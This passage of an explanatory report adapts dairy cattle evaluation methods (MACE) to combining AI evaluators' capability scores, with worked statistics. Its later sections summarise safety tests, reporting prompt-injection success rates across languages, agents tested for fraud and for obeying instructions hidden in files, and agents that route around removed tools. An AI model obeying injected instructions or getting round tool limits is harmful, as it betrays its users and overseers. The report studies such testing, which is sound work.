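The estimated means are 10.5 for country 1 and 1.2 for country 2. Bull 1's ten daughters in country 1 average 45.5 above the mean there, which would alone give him an estimate of about +23. His hundred daughters in country 2 are also well above that country's mean, which raises the estimate to +31.1. About two-thirds of this comes from the daughters in country 2, because there are ten times as many of them.

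Bull 2 has no daughters in country 2, but his son, bull 5, did badly there, and this lowers bull 2's rating in country 1. Bull 2's own daughters would put him at about −22 on country 1's scale, and his son's record accounts for nearly all of the further drop to −26.5. Bull 5 ranks last in country 1, although he has no daughters there.

All five bulls rank in the same order in both countries, which can easily happen with a correlation of 0.89 and so few bulls. Rankings differ more in real results. HAPIH's *Mace results for production trait milk*, from Croatia's agriculture and food agency, lists Simmental bulls on four national scales. These are the figures for a bull called Winnor:

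| | Germany and Austria | Croatia | Italy | Slovenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughters | 200 | 1,739 | 0 | 0 |
| Value for milk | 1,235 | 117 | 596 | 128 |
| Reliability | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Position from the top | 0.7% | 21.5% | 8.5% | 3.3% |

Winnor ranks near the very top in Germany and Austria but only in about the top quarter in Croatia. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because each figure is based on at least 200 daughters. The cause could be farming conditions or national methods, but the table can't show which. Italy and Slovenia get a usable prediction for him even though none of his daughters have been milked there.

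### Two evaluators and one AI model

The same calculation works for two AI evaluators. Suppose A and B both measure hacking ability, but with different tools and budgets. We scale true ability under each evaluator's conditions to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that the two abilities correlate at 0.85. A's long test has a reliability of 0.9, and B's short test has a reliability of 0.5. We want to estimate how capable the model is under B's conditions.

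A's raw result has a variance of 1/0.9, or 1.11, of which 1 is true ability and 0.11 is error. B's has a variance of 1/0.5, or 2. If the errors are independent, the two results have a covariance of 0.85. The best weights, *w*A and *w*B, solve two equations:

1.11 *w*A + 0.85 *w*B = 0.85

0.85 *w*A + 2 *w*B = 1

The right-hand side of each equation is the covariance between one result and the ability we want to estimate. Solving the equations gives a weight of 0.57 for A's result and 0.26 for B's.

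| Evidence about ability under B's conditions | Weight on A | Weight on B | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's result alone | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A's result alone | 0.77 | – | 0.65 |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Both, wrongly assuming a correlation of 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.91 stated, 0.70 in fact |

A's result gets more than twice the weight of B's, even though A tested the model under the wrong conditions. A's result alone has a reliability of 0.9 × 0.85², or 0.65, which makes it more reliable than B's short test, and combining the two is more reliable than using either alone.

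Treating the two abilities as one (last row) lowers the true reliability of the estimate somewhat, from 0.74 to 0.70, but makes the stated reliability far too high. An institute relying on the stated figure would expect a typical error of 0.30 standard deviations, when the typical error is really 0.56.

How much harm comes from assuming a single ability depends on the correlation. At 0.95, the assumption would lower true reliability by less than 0.01, but the stated reliability would still be too high, at 0.91 instead of 0.84.

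The statistical model can also rank AI models differently for each evaluator when the correlation is below 1. Suppose AI model X scores 1.5 with evaluator A and 0.5 with evaluator B, while Y scores 1.2 with A and 1.5 with B. On A's scale, where A's result has a weight of 0.85 and B's has 0.06, X leads by 1.31 to 1.12. On B's scale, Y leads by 1.07 to 0.98. A single-ability model would rank X first for both evaluators, at 1.27 to 1.12.

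### CAISI's single scale

CAISI and Epoch AI have built the closest existing equivalents to MACE in AI. Both combine many tests into one scale, so the tests correspond to the countries in MACE.

CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory, the one-parameter logistic model. Each AI model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

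A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. Fitting all the results together estimates both abilities and difficulties, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that most others fail. The method can also estimate scores when some results are missing. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of its set of 285 hacking challenges and used the fitted statistical model to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set.

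CAISI chose this form for its "simplicity and strong predictive performance", though its DeepSeek report gives no figure for predictive performance. The fit covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

The results for three of the models show what a single scale can hide. All the rows except the last are percentages.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 32 | 46 |
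| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 73 | 79 |
| PortBench (software) | 44 | 41 | 60 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | – | 63 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 90 | 92 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 93 | 95 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 92 | 94 |
| Overall score, with 95% interval | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 |

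V4 Pro is 51 points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, so its odds of solving any given task are about a third higher. On a task that GPT-5.4 mini solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 57% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the interval for the difference is ±√(28² + 46²), or ±54 points, which just includes zero. V4 Pro is probably the better model on this scale, but the evidence falls slightly short of the usual standard. Because both models took mostly the same tasks, the errors may partly cancel, and the true interval may be narrower.

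Most of the lead comes from mathematics. The two models are level or nearly level on hacking, software and FrontierScience. The largest gap on a mathematics test is 7 points, which is about two of the test's 30 problems. GPT-5.4 mini has no score for ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6. A single-ability model in effect assumes that the missing score would have been in line with GPT-5.4 mini's other results. If GPT-5.4 mini is unusually good or bad at abstract reasoning, its estimate of 749 is wrong by an amount that the interval doesn't account for.

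Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, which should give it about three times the odds of success on every task. It has a large lead on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but V4 Pro scored slightly higher on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. Chance could explain those four small gaps. But if Opus 4.6 had three times the odds on FrontierScience, V4 Pro would have been clearly behind there, because scores on that test are far from 100%. The two models therefore probably differ in which tasks they are good at, as well as in overall ability.

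CAISI has since fitted a separate scale for hacking. In its July 2026 report, it placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) for overall capability, but level with Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) for hacking. Fitting separate scales is a step toward treating abilities as distinct traits, but a model that also estimated the correlation between them could use results for one ability to improve estimates of the other.

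CAISI's weights also differ from Interbull's. In the DeepSeek report, each of five domains counts equally, and so does each benchmark within a domain. A problem from the 30-problem mathematics test therefore counts almost twice as much as one from the 58-problem test, and the only abstract reasoning benchmark gets a fifth of the total weight. This is a reasonable way to define "overall capability". Breeders also choose weights, but they first estimate each trait using all the available evidence, and then combine the traits into an index with explicit weights, like the Irish profit index. Because the two steps are separate, a farmer who cares only about fertility can ignore the index.

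### Epoch AI's stitched benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, whose conversion from general capability to time horizons appeared in the previous section, built their capability score by stitching benchmarks together. Their equation is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses. The slope, α, lets some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. The fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a complete table would have. It excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because they would have done little to link the benchmarks.

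Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty, or stretching the whole scale, would not change how well the model fits the data. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the base and the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

They acknowledge that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. They used one because few people had tried combining benchmarks, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would be informative. This single-number version fits fairly well. It explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

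Those figures are less reassuring for anyone choosing between close rivals, because the data include models from several years. Suppose general ability varies by 20 percentage points across old and new models, and each model's particular strengths add 8 points of variation. General ability would then explain 86% of the differences in scores, but only 12% among rivals whose general ability varies by 3 points. The top ten models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other, less than half a year's progress at the average rate.

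Epoch AI's method also has no term for the evaluator. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, but others come from outside sources that generally used different scaffolds for different models. If one source consistently gets higher scores than another, the method attributes the difference to the models, the benchmarks or chance. It also gives a score from a short test the same weight as one from a long test.

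This table compares the methods with Schaeffer's two models:

| | Own base for each country or test | Own scale for each | Rankings can differ | What sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer's 1985 model | Yes | No | No | Number of daughters |
| CAISI | Yes, for each task | No | No | Equal for each domain, and for each benchmark within it |
| Epoch AI | Yes | Yes | No | Equal for each score |
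| MACE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Effective number of daughters |

Stitching also depends on enough links. Epoch AI now maintains the index, which uses 41 benchmarks. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, although both use the same method. Breeders had the same problem comparing countries that shared few bulls.

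### More than one ability

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of item response theory in which each AI model has several abilities instead of one. Each item has a loading for each ability, and the loading determines how much that ability matters for the item. A hacking task might depend heavily on coding and slightly on mathematics.

The difficulty is deciding what the abilities are. In the exploratory approach, the analyst estimates the loadings from the data and names the abilities afterwards. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that abilities found this way are a product of the analysis and not a falsifiable hypothesis. The paper instead fixes the loadings in advance, using the subject categories that MMLU's designers chose, and tests whether they fit the data.

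Modeling several abilities can also make the results less stable. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refits Epoch AI's index with four abilities, including agentic capabilities and fluid intelligence, and compares AI models with groups of people. Four of its ten runs converged to a second solution, which shifted the estimated dates when AI overtakes some of those groups by a few months to several years.

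MACE avoids both problems by defining each country as a separate trait instead of looking for hidden abilities, so nobody has to name or count the traits. The only unknown is how strongly the traits correlate. An AI version could likewise treat "hacking as CAISI measures it" and "hacking as UK AISI measures it" as two traits.

### A version of MACE for AI

For one capability, such as hacking, the model would be:

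score in log-odds = evaluator mean + generation effect + AI model effect + error

The generation effect takes the place of the group effect. Shrinking a new model toward the average of older ones can hide a real jump in ability, as in the example of the model that solved 6 out of 10 tasks. If each period of, say, six months has its own average, the method shrinks new models toward other new models instead. This helps only once several models from the period have results, because one model can't establish an average. The first model of a new generation would still need a warning beside its score.

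Every evaluator would have to supply:

- The exact version of each AI model it tested. This corresponds to a bull's international identity number.
- The raw result on the capability. Evaluators that publish raw percentages can skip deregression. Those that publish estimates from a method such as HiBayES, which has already pulled results toward an average, can't.
- The effective number of items, with allowance for repeated attempts and for groups of similar items.
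- Which items it shares with other evaluators. For secret items, coded labels would be enough.
- Results on plenty of anchor models. Ten evaluators have 45 correlations between them for each capability. Even with perfectly measured scores, 20 anchors would leave an estimated correlation of 0.85 with a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.94.

The list doesn't include the test items, so evaluators could keep them secret. Combining summaries may lose little compared with pooling the underlying data. VanRaden and Sullivan simulated DNA data for 8,193 Brown Swiss bulls in nine countries. Having each country do its own genomic evaluation and combining the results with a modified MACE improved reliability about as much as analyzing all the DNA data together, and it needed less computing. They ran the simulation only once, so small differences between the two approaches could be due to chance.

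Shared questions matter because MACE assumes independent errors. That is reasonable for traditional bull evaluation, since each cow gives milk in only one country. The assumption fails when two AI evaluators share questions. Suppose both use the same protocol, each result has a reliability of 0.5, and their errors correlate at 0.8 because most of the questions are the same. A method that assumes independent errors would give the combined result a reliability of 0.67, but the true figure is 0.53, barely higher than the 0.5 from one test alone.

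Breeders met this problem when countries began to share DNA data. VanRaden and Sullivan estimate the correlation between two countries' errors from the genetic correlation, the fraction of DNA-tested bulls that both countries use, and the share of each country's evidence that comes from DNA. An AI version could use the fraction of shared items similarly. But shared items also help rank models, because all the models face the same difficult questions. The method would have to allow for both effects, which would probably require results for each item.

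Noisy items shouldn't be an obstacle in themselves. Mark (2005), in *International Genetic Evaluations for Udder Health Traits in Dairy Cattle*, found that deregression and MACE worked satisfactorily for clinical mastitis, an udder infection with a heritability of 0.02. At that heritability, a bull needs about 200 daughters to reach a reliability of one half, while an AI model in the earlier illustration needed about 32 items. The trouble in AI is that some agent tests have fewer than 32 items and there are few models to compare, whereas breeders estimate correlations from hundreds or thousands of bulls.

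Adding old AI models would increase the sample size but could distort the scale. Weigel and Banos (1997) cite a Dutch finding that the genetic standard deviation was 6% larger among bulls of mostly North American Holstein ancestry than in a file that also included the older Dutch Friesians. Farmers were no longer choosing from the older cattle. Interbull later excluded Holstein bulls more than 17 years old. AI evaluators would need a much shorter limit, perhaps two years, which would again leave them with a small sample.

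Reversibility would also need care. If an institute submits a raw score of 62% and gets back an estimate of 58%, it may think foreign data caused the change, when the cause was ordinary shrinkage. The organisers could avoid this by first calculating each institute's estimates from its own data alone. A model that nobody else had tested would then keep its institute's estimate, unless related models had foreign results.

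### Can model families replace pedigree?

MACE uses pedigree to add evidence about bulls with few daughters and to indirectly link countries that share few bulls. Model families could in principle serve both purposes in AI evaluation.

Some evidence suggests that a model's ancestry helps predict its scores. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) uses records of which models developers derived from which others, including models made by merging two parents. Adding this information to a standard method for filling gaps in a table of scores raised the correlation between predicted and true performance by up to 7–10 percentage points on certain tasks, so typical gains are probably smaller. The method can also estimate scores for a newly derived model that nobody has tested.

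This works where a model's ancestry is known, which is mainly the case for open-weight models adapted from other open-weight models. Even then, an evaluator would have to use past models to estimate how closely offspring resemble their parents, with separate estimates for light adaptation, merging and training from scratch.

Knowing a model's family can still help predict its strengths, such as the Claude models' better-than-expected software scores. MACE estimates group effects separately for each country, so an AI version could estimate a separate average for each developer's models under each evaluator's protocol. That would help if, for example, CAISI's plain agent suits one developer's models better than another's.

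Relying on a model's family to estimate its dangerous capabilities would be a mistake. If someone trains an open-weight model further on hacking, they change the ability that an institute wants to measure, and the parent's low score would make the estimate for the new model too low. It seems best to use families to decide which models to test first, and to give them little or no weight in a published score.

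Judging by the cattle evidence, leaving them out would probably reduce accuracy only a little. Weigel and Powell looked separately at 559 cases in which the bull's father already had an evaluation in the importing country. Pedigree should have helped MACE most in these cases, but MACE's predictions were only slightly more accurate than those of conversion equations, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

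### Evaluators that share no results

MACE can also make predictions for a country that has submitted nothing, if someone supplies the correlations. Torsell tested this by predicting bulls' merit in Argentina from other countries' results, then comparing the top 100 with the top 100 from a run that included Argentine data. The two lists shared between 37 and 67 bulls, depending on the correlations she used.

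Using the same correlations as the full run gave the best match, but a country with no data wouldn't have them. More realistic choices were to predict the correlations from descriptions of farming conditions and evaluation methods, or to assume the same value for every country.

An institute with classified tests could use this method to roughly predict how new models would do under its own conditions. It could improve these predictions without revealing any scores by using the anchor models to estimate how its results correlate with the other evaluators' results, and then combining their published results itself.

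### When the extra traits are worth having

More than twenty years of routine use don't show that MACE predicts better than simpler methods in every setting. In Weigel and Powell's comparison, its average accuracy was almost identical to that of conversion equations. The two methods also tied in the 132 cases where MACE placed a bull at least a quarter of a genetic standard deviation away from the conversion line, and so predicted that he would rank differently abroad. If MACE had been right about these bulls, it should have clearly beaten the equations. The average correlation with the bulls' later scores was 0.77 for milk, 0.81 for fat and 0.78 for protein, whether the prediction came from MACE or from the older type of equation.

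They blame the shortage of shared bulls, but the two-evaluator example also suggests a second reason. All six importing countries were in Europe or North America, and Torsell puts correlations for milk production within the northern hemisphere at roughly 0.85 to 0.90. When correlations are this high, allowing for different rankings improves the estimates only a little, and errors in the correlations can cancel that gain. The method should matter more between countries such as the United States and New Zealand, where the correlation is about 0.75, but their study didn't cover that case.

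When correlations are higher still, splitting the data can make predictions less accurate. Earlier studies had found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 for milk yield between regions of the United States. Norman, VanRaden and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of National and Regional Sire Evaluations in Predicting Future-Daughter Milk Yield*, tested whether regional evaluations would still serve farmers better than the national one. They calculated both from cows that had first calved before 1992 and checked them against cows that calved later. The national evaluation predicted milk yield better, even within regions, because it used many more daughters. The top 100 bulls in the regional rankings were worse by 25 to 173 kg of milk than the top 100 in the national ranking.

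AI institutes could follow the same rule. Those that use the same scaffold, budget and scoring should pool their results as one trait, provided that their scores for the anchor models agree. An institute's results should be treated as a separate trait only if its protocol is clearly different, such as giving agents twenty times as many tokens. Ten institutes using three protocols between them would then need to estimate only three correlations for each capability instead of 45, and each estimate could use anchor models from several institutes.

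## Handling models that rank differently under different conditions

When two protocols clearly differ, the best model under one may not be the best under the other. Breeders handle a similar problem with an idea from the geneticist Douglas Falconer, who in 1952 proposed treating one trait in two environments as two correlated traits. Growth on plentiful feed and growth on poor feed, for example, may depend on partly different genes. Breeders can then analyze them with the same methods they use for milk yield and fertility. MACE applies this idea with countries as the environments.

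### Changes of spread and changes of order

A new environment can widen or narrow the differences between bulls while leaving their order alone, or it can change the order. Suppose true merit has standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂ in two environments and a correlation of *r* between them. If we measure each bull from the average in each environment, the change in his merit between the two has a variance of

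(σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − *r*)

The left term comes from the change in spread, and the right term from the imperfect correlation. With standard deviations of 10 and 6 and a correlation of 1, the variance is 16 and no bull changes places. With standard deviations of 10 in both environments and a correlation of 0.92, the variance is also 16, but some bulls change places. A large interaction therefore doesn't always mean the ranking changes.

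The correlation, *r*, also gives the share of pairs that change order. If true merits follow a bell curve in both environments, two bulls picked at random change order with probability arccos(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians. At a correlation of 0.90, that is 14% of pairs.

### How much dairy rankings change between countries

For milk production, bull evaluations in the United States correlate less closely with those in New Zealand (about 0.75) than with those in other northern countries. New Zealand's cows live mainly on grazed grass, while most American cows eat stored feed and grain, so it isn't surprising that somewhat different bulls do well in each.

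Average scores on a single scale can't show whether bulls rank differently under different conditions. NAV's *INTERBULL breeding values calculated December 2025* (2025), from the joint evaluation of Denmark, Finland and Sweden, compares foreign Holstein bulls on the Nordic scale. American bulls average 112.4 for yield and New Zealand bulls 88.0. New Zealand's bulls might be worse for yield everywhere, or they might be good for grass-based farms but poorly suited to Nordic ones. To tell which, we would need the same bulls' values on New Zealand's scale.

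Correlations between countries vary more for health traits. Mark estimated them for somatic cell count, a measure of white blood cells in milk that rises with udder infection, among Holsteins in 12 countries. The estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.97, with a median of 0.88. Climate and management may explain some of this variation, but national methods may too, since the heritabilities that countries used for the trait in 2005 ranged from 0.08 to 0.43.

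| Correlation | Example | Random pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Somatic cell count, highest | 8% |
| 0.88 | Somatic cell count, median | 16% |
| 0.75 | Milk production, United States and New Zealand | 23% |
| 0.47 | Somatic cell count, lowest | 34% |

Top bulls swap places more often than random pairs because they are closer in merit. Suppose two bulls differ by 0.2 standard deviations in true merit in the United States. If the correlation between merit there and in New Zealand is 0.75, the chance that they swap places in New Zealand is about 44%. Even at a correlation of 0.95, it would be 33%. Larger falls also happen. For example, the Simmental bull Winnor ranked far lower in Croatia than in Germany and Austria. The leading AI models are often close together too, so evaluators should expect their order to change under new conditions even when the correlation between conditions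 is high.

Breeders don't always combine results from different countries. NAV reports that the international evaluation of Red breeds includes calving ease but leaves out stillbirth, because the correlations between countries were too low. But a foreign score can be more useful than a domestic one. Only the Nordic countries evaluated bulls for clinical mastitis, the udder infection itself, while others relied on somatic cell count. Mark found that breeders outside the Nordic countries could reduce mastitis most by selecting bulls on the Danish mastitis scale rather than their own cell-count scale. Similarly, an AI institute with only a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge might learn more about a model's hacking ability from another institute's practical test.

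### Estimating a correlation between two AI evaluators

The correlation between two evaluators' published scores understates the correlation between true abilities, because chance errors weaken it. A simple correction, which Mark credits to Calo and colleagues (1973), divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two evaluators' scores for their shared models correlate at 0.72, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the estimate is

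0.72 / √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.85

The reliabilities and the correlation have to come from the same set of models. If the reliabilities come from a more varied set, they will be too high and the correction too small. If they are too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. With reliabilities of 0.7 for both evaluators, for example, the same observed correlation would give an impossible 1.03.

Like MACE, the correction assumes independent errors, so shared questions distort it. If the errors in this example correlated at 0.8, the true correlation would be 0.72 instead of 0.85. Evaluators can avoid this by calculating the correlation from questions they don't share, or by estimating the shared error from results for each question.

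The number of shared models is a bigger problem. These are approximate 95% intervals for the corrected correlation of 0.85, if we treat the reliabilities as known and cut the intervals off at 1:

| Shared models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.52 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 60 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.76 to 0.92 |

With 20 models, two evaluators couldn't tell whether they were measuring the same ability or two fairly different ones.

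Breeders have had the same trouble with small populations. Mark estimated correlations for an udder trait in Ayrshire cattle from nine weakly linked countries, using several methods and sets of assumptions. Estimates of the same correlation differed by up to 1.03, more than the difference between no correlation and a perfect one. The choice of method made essentially no difference for the pair of countries that shared the most bulls, 61. Ayrshire countries in the udder health evaluation shared an average of only 15 bulls, compared with 132 for Holstein countries.

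The Interbull Centre reduces the problem by estimating correlations from a well-connected subset of bulls. It also has many correlations to estimate, such as the 253 between the 23 Holstein populations in the August 2005 udder health evaluation, so it works on subsets of countries and assembles the results into one table.

A table assembled this way can be mathematically impossible. Suppose country A correlates at 0.95 with both B and C, but the estimate for B and C is 0.60. If B and C are both that close to A, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.805. The table therefore implies that some combinations of the three traits have negative variance, and the MACE equations would not make sense with it. The Centre repairs such tables by "bending" them, which means changing the correlations until they are consistent. It makes sense to change the least certain estimates most, so if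 B and C share only a few bulls, most of the correction should go into the 0.60.

Another remedy is to start from a reasonable guess at the correlation. Mark suggests using Holstein correlations as a starting point for Ayrshires, since nearly all the countries with Ayrshires also have Holsteins and define the traits similarly. For weakly linked populations, a method that combined prior estimates with the data and allowed for their uncertainty predicted young bulls' merit on foreign scales 11–15% better than ordinary MACE. Two AI evaluators with many shared results in mathematics but few in hacking could likewise use their mathematics correlation as a starting point for hacking. That seems reasonable if they differ mainly in prompting or scoring, but less so if they differ mainly in budget, which probably matters much more for hacking.

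### Safeguards in ten languages

No joint exercise by the AI institutes has yet tested enough models to estimate such a correlation, but some show how differences between models change with conditions. One tested safeguards in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property. They also used prompt injections, in which part of the prompt is meant to override the model's instructions. The full set had 699 prompts, but the testers used only part of it in some languages. Human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable.

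Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report average acceptability of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, without saying which is which. In every language, both models stayed within roughly 10–15% of their English results. The differences between languages are mostly shifts in the level of the scores.

Japan's institute also ran its own tests, where the gap between the models changed a lot. These are the percentages of prompt injections that succeeded, so lower is better:

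| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 26.3 | 63.7 |
| Model 2 | 23 | 33 |
| Gap | 3.3 | 30.7 |

Model 2 scored as safer in both languages, but the gap was wider in Japanese. The gap is also about seven times as wide in log-odds, so the difference isn't an artefact of using percentages. With 251 prompts, the English gap has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to tell which model was safer in English. The Japanese gap is about seven standard errors. The test therefore gives strong evidence that language affected the two models differently, but it can't show whether language changed their order.

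The effect of language also depended on the type of harm. On questions about private and sensitive information, Model 1 did slightly better in Japanese than in English, with 91.7% of its answers acceptable compared with 89.6%, a difference of one answer. In French, each model's average result was within about 1% of its English result. But both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injections, and these differences nearly cancelled out. An average over harms could therefore hide a serious weakness in one language.

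Some of the differences between languages came from measurement. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), automated grading made results look fairly comparable across languages, but human reviewers found discrepancies, especially in Telugu and Farsi. In Japanese, the automated grader and human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels. But Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses.

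It is also unclear how well these tests measured performance in the intended language. In one of Japan's tests, 62% of the outputs were in English although the prompts were in Japanese. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. Evaluators should record the prompt's language and the response's language as separate conditions.

### Agents with different tools, budgets and settings

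In one part of the Network's 2025 exercise on AI agents, testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether the models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. A model passed by, for example, refusing a harmful task or completing a harmless one without obeying instructions hidden in a file. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for Model A, a larger closed model, and 23% for Model B, a smaller open-weight one. Model A was ahead in every language, but its lead was largest in English and smaller in Mandarin and French, so again only the spread changed.

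South Korea's institute tested several other models in large and small versions. The larger version generally passed more often, but in one family the smaller version did better on fraud. If this difference is real, the two versions rank differently on two kinds of task. AI graders scored these runs, and Seah and colleagues suspect that the graders may have missed some of the larger model's failures.

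The other part tested two open models, E and F, on hacking challenges. The British, European Union and Australian teams changed one setting at a time, with ten attempts at each task. On a set of 79 challenges called Intercode, Model E kept its lead under all three prompts:

| Success rate on Intercode, % | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 67.5 | 56.5 |
| Prompt asking for more reasoning | 62.0 | 55.6 |
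| Step-by-step prompt with an example | 62.8 | 50.8 |

Token budget seems to matter more. The researchers simulated smaller budgets by counting a success only if the agent had used fewer tokens than the limit. Model F's success rate rose faster at first and passed 50% at 125,000 tokens, so it probably leads at small budgets, while Model E leads at large ones. These simulated limits are only an approximation, because an agent that knows it has few tokens left might work differently. On Cybench, a harder set of 40 challenges, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures, often after repeating itself, whereas Model F tended to give up early.

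Temperature may also have changed the order. Between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. If Model E began near the 67.5% above, it would have ended at about 41%, well behind Model F. But only Model F had settings that prevented it from choosing unlikely words, which probably kept its score steady at high temperatures. An evaluator who recorded only "temperature 1.15" would wrongly treat the two models' conditions as the same environment.

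Success rates fell only slightly when the testers removed tools, though Model E had more trouble without the command line. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents ran Python through the command line, and when they removed the command-line tool, the agents reached the command line from Python. Both remained on the machine, so removing either tool didn't make the environment very different.

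Faults in a test can also look like an interaction. Some hacking tasks had missing files or failed internet connections, and a keyword search flagged such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Repairing the test might narrow the gap between the models, even though neither had changed. Evaluators should look for these faults before deciding that two models suit different conditions.

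### Re-ranking between safety tests

Larger studies have enough models to estimate correlations, but they mostly compare different tests under one protocol. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, using the same temperature and output limit throughout. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then asked how many underlying abilities could explain the pattern among the 134 models with complete scores.

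A single ability explained 47% of the variation and fitted poorly. Three abilities explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Two tests of refusal, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. At a correlation of −0.7, about three-quarters of pairs of models rank in opposite orders on the two tests.

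The models clearly rank differently on the two tests, but the tests measure different traits, rather than the same trait in different environments. A model that refuses a lot does well on one test and badly on the other, just as a bull can be good for milk and bad for fertility. Anyone combining the two into a single safety ranking would have to decide how much unnecessary refusal is acceptable, which can't be settled by statistics.

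*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models quite differently, with some correlations near or below zero. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another.

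Test format also affected the rankings. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers checked whether tests ranked models more similarly when they shared a concept or a format, such as multiple choice or free responses graded by an AI model. Sharing a format predicted similarity about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A multiple-choice version of one refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with other refusal tests. This suggests that evaluators should treat format as a separate condition, although the kinds of questions may also have differed between formats.

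Part of the study comes close to comparing two evaluators. Desai and colleagues checked their rankings against those of HELM, a large benchmark project, on 14 tests that both had run. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of the tests but only 0.25 on the other four, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs didn't, which affected how models formatted their answers. But the comparison covered just three models. Without ties, a rank correlation between three models can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two models can change the average considerably. The result is a good reason to check answer formats, but it is weak evidence of how often evaluators' rankings differ in general.

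The study also has a useful method for deciding whether two tests need separate rankings. The researchers hid 20% of the individual results for each pair of tests and predicted them in two ways, once with a single ability for each model and once with a separate ability for each test. They scored the predictions by how often a success had been given a higher chance of success than a failure. Separate abilities improved this score by 0.062 for pairs of a refusal test and an over-refusal test, but by only 0.021 for pairs of refusal tests. AI institutes could do the same with one test run under two conditions. If separate abilities don't improve the predictions, one ranking is probably enough.

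### Grouping farms by climate and management

Countries are a convenient way to divide up environments because each has its own evaluation, but the conditions that affect cows don't always follow borders. A large country may contain both hot, dry regions and cool, wet ones, and a grazing farm in Ireland may have more in common with one in New Zealand than with an indoor farm elsewhere in Europe.

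Weigel and Rekaya (2000) therefore proposed a herd-cluster model, which groups herds by their characteristics regardless of country. Zwald and colleagues (2003) applied it to Holstein herds in 17 countries, clustering them by climate, management and genetics, with measures such as temperature, rainfall and herd size. The model treats milk yield in each cluster as a separate trait, so a bull gets a value for each cluster. A farmer would use the values for herds like his own.

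This approach would reduce the number of correlations to estimate from 136 between seventeen countries to 10 between five clusters, and each cluster could draw on bulls from many countries. Analysing all the cows with one model also removes differences caused by national methods. But it needs records from individual cows, and the international service still evaluates bulls by country. Splitting herds also helps only if the groups differ enough, and the American regions were too alike.

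### Which conditions define an AI environment?

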